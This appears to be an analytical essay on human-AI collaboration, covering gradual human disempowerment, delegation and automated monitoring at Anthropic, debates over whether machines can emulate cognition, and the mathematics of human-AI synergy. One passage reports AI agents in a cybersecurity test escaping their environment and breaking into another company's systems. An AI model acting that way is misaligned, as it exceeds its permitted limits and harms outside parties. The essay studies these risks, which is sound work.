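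People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so businesses make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour and that consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output. If AI did most of the work, far less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to serve them. In their simplified model, wages rise early in automation and collapse before machines can do everything. People in such an economy might take the rising wages as proof that automation was good for them.

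Culture has depended on people to hold beliefs and pass them on. A belief can spread without being good for anyone, but one that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with it. If AI systems could create beliefs and pass them on to one another, a harmful belief could survive without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder possible outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

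A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who fears this has a reason to compromise. Machines would not refuse unless somebody had designed them to. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. A government funded by AI profits might also become less responsive, even if it still held elections.

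Of the three accounts, the one about government has the best evidence, because states funded by oil give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens' work less. But these states still employ human officials and soldiers, so they are only a partial precedent. The account of culture is the most speculative, since no one has observed a culture that could survive without people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In the relative kind, people might live comfortably on public payments or investments while machines made more and more of the decisions. In the absolute kind, machines would outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities. The two call for different responses, because generous payments could prevent poverty but would not restore people's influence.

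### Whether people could take control back

People usually hope that one part of society will correct another. If the economy stops serving people, for instance, voters can make the government tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden onto the government. Citizens who lived on public payments would depend on the state, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could also use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

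People might also never find an obvious moment to resist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional process with many participants and no single defining event. A hospital that fires all its radiologists in one day will face protests, but it may face none if it loses them gradually by leaving each post empty when somebody retires.

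The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people who expect a change also organise against it. He uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Beliefs about AI could have equally large effects, whether or not they are true. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect machines to surpass them soon.

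Jedlička disputes the premise that people cannot take control back. His objection also casts doubt on the premise that competition will push firms to drop the human step, since angry voters can demand laws against it. He is right that predicting powerless people from better AI alone leaves out politics. But he understates how much Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance. They discuss protest and revolution, and fear that governments with advanced surveillance will be able to stop both before they start. Jedlička also doesn't show that opposition would succeed. He argues that the future could branch or reverse, but it might also branch towards something worse, such as a violent conflict over AI.

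The chance of recovery probably depends on timing. A hospital that still has half its radiologists can hire and train more, but one that closed its training programme twenty years ago would have to find teachers and then spend years rebuilding it. Opposition is therefore most useful early, when the harm is hardest to prove. Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking for early signs, such as the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision. The researchers also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

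### How much people delegate now

Torreggiani and colleagues recount that in July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Control was lost in the sense that the agents acted outside the limits set for them, but the incident does not show that people are gradually handing over their authority.

Evidence about gradual delegation has to come from ordinary work, and much of it comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that in an early analysis of how people used Claude, 57 per cent of the use was collaborative, and Claude performed the task directly in the other 43 per cent. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the distinction subtle.

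More recently, Anthropic studied how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works before it stops. In the longest sessions, that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. It rose smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users were also delegating more to models they already had. The figure covers only the longest sessions, so it may reflect a small group of enthusiastic users.

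The clearest rise is in Anthropic's research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index the company published in September 2026. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

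Anthropic based the index on internal records, including messages between employees, and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of any standard method. Claude's share could also rise without staff handing over any of their existing work. If they kept doing 100 tasks themselves and had Claude lead 35 new ones they would never have had time for, Claude would lead 26 per cent of the total.

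These figures support the claim that work is moving to machines, at least in one company with good reason to use its own product, but they do not show that authority has moved too. A person still gives the instruction and supervises the result at AL4, and the absence of AL5 is evidence against a complete transfer. It is harder to say how much a supervisor at AL4 really decides, because the scale records who does the work, not how carefully anyone checks it.

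Anthropic has also delegated much of the checking to automated systems. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most heavily used internal platform, and an automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 went to people. At five minutes per record, reading everything flagged would take more than 200 full-time staff. Anthropic's staff also direct the agents and review their code, so those 50 cases are only part of the human oversight. But automated systems select those cases, so people are unlikely to see a problem that the systems miss.

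METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its findings in November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its research, though it was very unsure of that figure too. This supports the premise that machines improve faster than people, because each generation of models helps build the next.

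METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. This fits the index if Claude leads many routine tasks and people keep the most important ones. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon become more important.

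Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish said that publishing it would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other companies how to go faster. He accepted that removing it makes METR's work harder to check. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that knowledge of how far AI research is automated depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Competition therefore gives companies a reason both to delegate more of their work to AI and to keep quiet about how much they have delegated.

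## Can machines emulate advanced human cognition?

A person can improve a machine's results only by supplying something the machine lacks. Suppose the hospital's model improves from reading 88 of every 100 scans correctly to reading 98. A radiologist who catches one of the two remaining errors raises the total only to 99, and still has to spend five minutes on every scan. The combination is worth having for its performance only until machines can do everything people do.

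Zheng and colleagues (2017) and Xu and colleagues (2021) denied that machines could ever completely replace human intuition, reasoning, abstract thinking and consciousness. But Xu and colleagues credit AI systems with some human-like learning and reasoning, which they say varies between designs and may partly depend on future technology. The claim therefore rules out only complete replacement, and a machine could take over nine tenths of a radiologist's reasoning without contradicting it.

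The list also combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a machine can match what people achieve, which researchers can test by comparing answers. The second is whether it reaches those answers by the same process as people. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any person but doesn't use the method children learn at school. The third is whether the machine has experiences, which comparing answers cannot settle.

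How long a human-machine partnership is worth having depends mostly on how well the machine performs. Copying the human process could even make a machine a worse partner, because a perfect copy of a radiologist would misread the same scans as the radiologist. Conscious experience matters where it gives a person information. A patient who squeezes a trigger for more pain relief knows how much it hurts, which sensors cannot measure. The patient would have this advantage even over a conscious machine, because the machine would not feel the patient's pain.

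### Reasons to expect difficulty

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to list the features that identify it. This was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write down every rule that a machine followed. Machine learning removes much of this obstacle, because a network can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs without anyone stating a rule. The network still needs recorded examples, so it cannot learn from an experienced nurse who can tell from a patient's manner that something is wrong but never records those judgements.

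The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that human skill does not consist of following rules at all. People who are familiar with a situation see at once what matters in it. A program that stores facts has to work out which are relevant, and any rule for doing so would need another rule about when to apply it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, illustrate the flexibility of human thinking with a person who can play chess, work out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel.

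Krinkin and Shichkina made a related complaint in 2022 about AI built on data alone. They define abstract thinking as replacing real things with symbols and then working with the symbols, and they wrote that no successful model could introduce its own symbols and give them meaning. They also said that neural networks could not apply what they had learned to another field. In their view, such a network performs one mental function, such as classification or translation, and does not amount to intelligence. That describes an image classifier fairly but current language models poorly, since a single model can translate a letter, write a program and discuss a diagnosis.

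The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent. We notice the effort of a chess game but overlook the far greater computation involved in picking up a piece. If Moravec was right, Zheng and colleagues chose the wrong abilities, because reasoning and abstraction should be among the first that machines master and handling a frightened patient among the last.

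In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues emphasised how little experience people need to learn a new task. They compared people with a neural network at Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, the network scored less than a tenth as much as people did after two. Later versions came close to the human score through better learning methods, but needed about as many hours of play as the first. Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to people's causal models, their understanding of what causes what. Someone with such a model of Frostbite can also pursue a new goal immediately, such as losing as quickly as possible, while the network would have to train again.

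This argument concerns how machines learned in 2017, and it might not apply to better methods. Other sceptics make stronger claims. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts their arguments by the type of limit involved. Some people think human language is beyond any computer, or would take one impossibly long to produce. Others think that language models cannot represent the necessary mechanisms, or that human thought is not computation. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of the arguments rest on learnability, the claim that a machine could have the ability but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data.

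### An attempted proof

Van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved a claim of this kind. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things that people might do in them. Each situation s is a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complex the situations are. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation s. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows:

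Given an integer K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 2 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, a guess succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. Its margin over guessing, ε(n), can be small, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The same condition applies to δ(n), her chance of finding such a program.

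Van Rooij and colleagues make other assumptions that favour their hypothetical engineer. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable algorithm exists. They also give her data without errors or bias and let her use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. If the problem is intractable even under these conditions, they reason, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

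A problem is intractable when the time needed to solve it grows explosively with its size. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about a million for n = 20. For n = 100, a computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years. (Proofs of this kind also assume that certain famous problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.)

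The main step connects Dr Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is a single digit, 0 or 1. The solver is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most a given length predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. An earlier result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling which is true is intractable.

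Now suppose that somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Give the method the pairs from the puzzle, treating each x as a situation and each y as the human response.
2. Run it many times, and test every program it produces on new pairs.
3. If the best program clearly beats coin-tossing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the "chance" case there is no good program to find, so the answer will almost certainly be right. In the "perfect" case the method has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats guessing, and repeating it makes success likely. If each run succeeded one time in ten, 50 runs would all fail only about 0.5 per cent of the time. The procedure is fast, so it would quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

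They conclude from this that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in easy tests but behaves differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language or perception. They also argue that engineers couldn't build the mind piece by piece, because a fast way of making and combining the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole.

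### Guerzhoy's reply

The proof's weak point is the meaning of D, which describes human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem. In the proof, the learning method has to work on any pairs the puzzle supplies, even if they have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that a method might learn well from human behaviour but fail on the puzzle's pairs. The method then couldn't be used to solve the puzzle, so there would be no contradiction.

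Human behaviour follows patterns. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people seldom utter random strings of letters. A learning method can exploit such patterns, just as image-recognition networks exploit how nearby parts of a photograph tend to belong together. Computer scientists call these built-in expectations inductive biases. They can help a great deal with a particular distribution, though not with every possible one.

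Guerzhoy tests the proof by substituting other tasks for human behaviour. The proof uses nothing specific to people, so it would equally show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use for testing. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above the midpoint of the scale. At most, then, van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no fast method can learn every distribution, which computer scientists already knew. That does not rule out a fast method for learning human behaviour in particular.

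This objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance as somewhat unnatural and say it has no special connection to human cognition. Their best hope of repairing the proof would be to show that human behaviour includes something just as hard. People can follow almost any procedure they are taught, so perhaps they could carry out calculations, such as those used in cryptography, whose results no machine could learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts this would help. People's working memory is small, so they would need pen and paper for such a long calculation, and if the data included their notes, the task might become learnable. Without the notes, a machine would fail to predict the results, but this would be as uninteresting as failing to guess the output of a secret code without the key.

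None of this proves that machines can learn to be human-like, and Guerzhoy does not say it does. He makes a more positive argument from evolution in his 2026 paper. If producing creatures capable of language were intractable, then either the usual assumption about hard problems is false or an astronomically unlikely event happened on Earth. This is a reason to doubt that the task is impossibly hard. But evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and it did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so we can infer little from the argument about what an engineer could do with a data centre.

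### Puzzles and unfamiliar games

Neither side has proof, so the best evidence about performance is what machines have done. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstraction directly, using puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-2* and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The best AI system they listed in May 2025 scored 3.0 per cent. By July 2026, the leading systems scored over 90 per cent.

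This is strong evidence that machines can form abstractions from a few examples, though some doubt remains about how widely they can do it. Developers can train models on many similar puzzles, so the scores may have risen faster than the models' general ability to form abstractions.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to the Frostbite comparison. An AI system plays small games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people, so it can't do well just by trying everything. People can solve all the games. The best system scored 0.5 per cent at the release, but by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent. Astra was tested with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every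 developer.

The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one may matter more to someone deciding whether to keep a human in a partnership, because they would use the model with the best software available. By either score, people have lost most of an advantage that looked almost complete six months earlier.

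These results count against Zheng and colleagues more than against van Rooij and colleagues. A machine could solve every puzzle while making moves that no human player would consider, so a perfect score would not show that it behaves like a person. But this difference would not matter to a hospital that only wants correct diagnoses.

### Longer tasks

Much human work takes days, far longer than a puzzle or game. METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50 per cent. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

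In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon rose sixtyfold, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which hardly affects that rise. METR later found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable because its collection contains too few tasks of that length.

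The choice of a 50 per cent success rate matters more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent but only about 15 minutes at 80 per cent. A hospital would want a success rate far above 80 per cent. The chart also does not show how reliable a person would be on a 16-hour task, because some people failed the tasks and METR takes its times only from those who succeeded.

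The tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually check. A manager who takes over a failing project may spend the first week finding out what needs to be done. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can complete a large, well-defined software task, but weaker evidence that it could replace the person who decided what the task should be.

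### Predicting people without explaining them

The strongest attempt to emulate human behaviour is a model called Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote the experiments out as text and used them to fine-tune Llama, a language model made by Meta. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns which one pays better. Centaur reads the choices and results so far and assigns a probability to each possible next choice. The higher the probability it gave to the choice the person then made, the better its prediction.

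Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did. It also beat nearly all the models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. Its predictions remained accurate when the researchers changed the story around a task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a choice between two. It also predicted behaviour in some kinds of task it had not been trained on.

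This counts against the view that no system trained on data could approximate human behaviour. But most of the experiments offer only a few options at a time, so they cover a small part of what people do. Outside them, Centaur can behave quite unlike a person. Bowers and colleagues (2025) reported in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people usually manage about seven.

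Critics also argue that Centaur can predict human choices without explaining them. Van Rooij and colleagues set out the reason before Centaur appeared. A computer can sort a list by many methods, such as swapping neighbouring items or inserting each item in its place, and brains, electronic circuits, water pipes or a group of people could carry out any of them. Someone who sees only the sorted list cannot tell which method produced it. Similarly, Centaur could predict every choice in an experiment by a process that no human mind uses. Its billions of internal numbers do not give psychologists an explanation of that process that they could check.

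Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur can still help psychologists look for an explanation. In one experiment, they identified choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple theory did not, and used them to improve the theory. The improved theory was a short description of a decision strategy that people could understand, and it predicted choices about as well as Centaur. This makes Centaur useful for studying the mind, but the claim that it works like a mind still has little support.

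Designers of hybrid systems could use either kind of model. A model that accurately predicts when a doctor will overlook something is enough to time a warning. But if the hospital changes the screen or the shift pattern, a model that only predicts may fail without anyone noticing, and a theory of why doctors overlook things would be a better guide.

### What people can still contribute

There is no longer good evidence that only people can abstract a rule from a few examples, or that machines cannot transfer learning from one field to another. People's advantage in quickly learning unfamiliar games went from near-total to disputed within a year. None of these tests involves a body, so they don't affect Moravec's point about perception and movement.

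The evidence is stronger that people contribute to long and loosely defined work. OpenAI's agents still needed human help with over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, and METR's work at Anthropic suggested that AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone. Both findings come from AI development, where the companies had strong reasons to automate what they could. But AI's time horizons have risen so quickly that people's advantage on eight-hour tasks may not last long enough to plan a career around.

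Private and local knowledge gives people a different kind of advantage, one that depends on access rather than intelligence. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer et al., 2022), people estimated house prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a photograph of the house, which the model did not have, could use it to adjust the model's estimates. A more intelligent model would still have lacked the photograph. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that a patient worked with asbestos has this advantage until someone enters the patient's job history into the system.

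## Do combinations outperform their better member?

A radiologist who has information the model lacks can correct some of its errors, but will sometimes overrule a correct answer. The two together outperform the model if the corrections outnumber these mistakes.

Let a be the machine's accuracy when it works alone. Suppose the person rescues a share r of the machine's errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers. The accuracy of the team is then

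T = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

The first term covers the correct answers that the person leaves alone, and the second covers the errors that the person puts right. The team beats the machine if it gains more from rescued answers than it loses from spoiled ones, which means that

r/s > a/(1 − a)

Suppose a radiologist corrects 40 per cent of a model's errors but wrongly overrules 3 per cent of its correct answers. A model that is 80 per cent accurate gets 8,000 of 10,000 scans right. The radiologist wrongly overrules 240 of those and corrects 800 of the other 2,000, so the team gets 8,560 right, or 85.6 per cent. If the model is 95 per cent accurate, the radiologist wrongly overrules 285 correct answers and corrects only 200 errors. The team then gets 94.15 per cent right, which is worse than the model alone.

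The radiologist is just as good in the second case, but has fewer errors to rescue and more correct answers to spoil. The ratio r/s is 13.3 in both cases. For the radiologist to improve overall accuracy, r/s has to exceed 4 when the model is 80 per cent accurate, 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. This radiologist would therefore improve the results of any model that is less than about 93 per cent accurate, and lower those of a more accurate model.

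r and s would probably change as the model improved. The remaining errors might be harder to spot, which would lower r. The radiologist might also overrule the model less often, which would lower s but could lower r too. Synergy is still possible with an accurate model, but only if the person makes far fewer careless overrides.

### Who wins the disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, study the same problem by looking at disagreements. They assume at first that when the human and the machine agree, the team accepts their shared answer. Under this assumption, they prove that a team achieves synergy exactly when it meets two conditions:

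- **Human correction:** when the team sides with the human against the machine, the machine is wrong more often than it is right.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the team sides with the machine against the human, the human is wrong more often than right.

If the machine is the more accurate partner, any team that beats it also beats the human, so only human correction needs checking. Human correction requires the human to rescue more answers than they spoil, which is the condition on r/s. People occasionally reject an answer that they and the machine both gave. For such cases, Campagner and colleagues also prove a general version of the condition, in which the net gain from settling disagreements must exceed any net loss from overturning shared answers.

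They then examined data from seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts Campagner and colleagues published.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | r/s | r/s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
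| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

The teams achieved synergy in three studies, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and the clinicians failed to correct its errors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that people who work with a much stronger machine may rely on it too much and stop catching its errors.

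Their counts suggest instead that clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies lost accuracy mainly by rejecting the AI's correct answers. They kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one 1,339 times, and gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 169 times. In the knee study, for example, they were still catching the AI's errors, keeping 202 of the 223 correct diagnoses that it contradicted, but they accepted only 46 of the 284 corrections it offered. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may have made them less willing to change it, which lowers accuracy when the AI is strong because the AI is then right in most disagreements.

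Campagner and colleagues present the seven cases as illustrations rather than a controlled test. All four failures involved a simulated AI system, while two of the three successes involved a real one, so the successes and failures differed in more than the AI's accuracy. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from only 288 judgements by seven orthopaedists. Some of that gain may come from clinicians looking at the image twice, since in ten of the judgements the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first but the clinician's final answer was right.

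The gap between the team and the machine can be even larger with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only their normal resources had a median of 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the researchers had written careful prompts for the model, while the doctors had to work out how to use it themselves. The trial therefore shows that access to a strong model is not enough to bring doctors up to its level, but doctors trained to use the model might do better.

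### Why no formula can guarantee a gain

A hospital might try to get around doctors' stubbornness by letting a formula settle disagreements between doctor and machine. Formulas for pooling independent judgments can work well, but they require knowing or assuming how the partners' errors are related. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) asked what a formula could guarantee without that knowledge.

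Peng and colleagues assumed that both partners are calibrated, meaning, as in pooling, that their stated probabilities are accurate. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, for instance by averaging them or by following whichever partner is more confident. They call a rule reliable if the team is never less accurate than its worse member, whatever the cases are like. This standard is much easier to meet than synergy.

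They proved that a reliable rule must always follow the same partner, except when the other partner is completely certain. Every other rule will do worse than both partners in some situation. Here is such a situation with 15 scans:

| Number of scans | Radiologist's probability | Model's probability | Scans with a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
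| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

Both partners are calibrated. Each gives a tumour probability of 0.9 to ten scans, nine of which show a tumour, and 0.4 to five scans, two of which do. Each alone would classify 12 of the 15 correctly. They disagree on two scans, neither of which shows a tumour. A rule that follows the more confident partner gets both wrong and classifies only 11 correctly. Averaging gives 0.65 on those two scans and makes the same mistakes. Following the less confident partner would get 13 right here, but would fail on other sets of scans.

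A partner can be right nine times in ten overall and still be wrong whenever the other partner disagrees. This can happen even when the partner gives its answer a probability of 0.95, though not when a calibrated partner gives a probability of 1, because such an answer is never wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one partner decide and allowing the other to overrule only obvious mistakes. A radiologist who did this would keep s close to zero, but might also correct few errors.

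The theorem means that calibrated probabilities alone cannot guarantee synergy, though it does not make synergy impossible or even unusual. Peng and colleagues find that it can help if the partners' errors are independent, which a hospital cannot simply assume, or if the hospital learns from past cases which partner to trust when they disagree. With enough scans like those in the table, it would learn that the less confident partner tends to be right. But the hospital must record both answers and later find out which was right.

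In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a seemingly simpler test. They say that a rule based on the partners' answers and confidence can achieve synergy only if the correlation between the partners' errors is below a threshold. When both partners have the same accuracy *a*, and *a* is close to 0.5, the threshold is roughly *a*.

Few useful partners are that close to guessing, and the test becomes unreliable for more accurate ones. For two partners of equal accuracy a, the published formula for the threshold reduces to a²/(1 − a). At 80 per cent accuracy this gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues give the threshold for this case as 0.8. They also write that nearly perfect partners need a correlation close to zero, but if the threshold roughly equalled a, it would rise towards 1 as accuracy increased. They explain in a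 footnote that the formula is exact only near chance, and that the threshold otherwise depends on how well each partner's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their general point about shared errors is sound, but a hospital should not use 0.8 as a cut-off.

### What the experiments show on average

The most widely cited evidence on synergy is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

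The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. It includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

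People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would score about 6 points more than people alone and about 2 points less than the better partner. The loss remained when the researchers removed any single experiment or paper. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that this loss was their most surprising finding.

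Results varied widely around the average, and the most important difference was which partner was stronger. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, although people still did much better with the AI than alone (by 0.74).

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI system that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

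The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so r/s had to exceed 2.7 in each case for the combination to beat it, and the difference in results came from the people. To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, the bird-watchers must have rescued at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. The people reading reviews must have spoiled at least 5 per cent of its correct answers, and more if they rescued any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The two examples fit this hypothesis but don't prove it. This judgement mattered a great deal in the systems they studied, because a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of them.

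The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. The difference may arise because creative work includes routine parts that a machine can fill in, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the machine each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams did better than either partner by 0.22 on average, but three experiments are too few to establish that the gain was real.

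The average loss of 0.23 predicts little about a particular team, because nearly all the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than from chance. The studies also left out tasks that neither partner can do alone. The benchmark is slightly too high, because it is the better of two measured scores and luck partly determines which score is higher.

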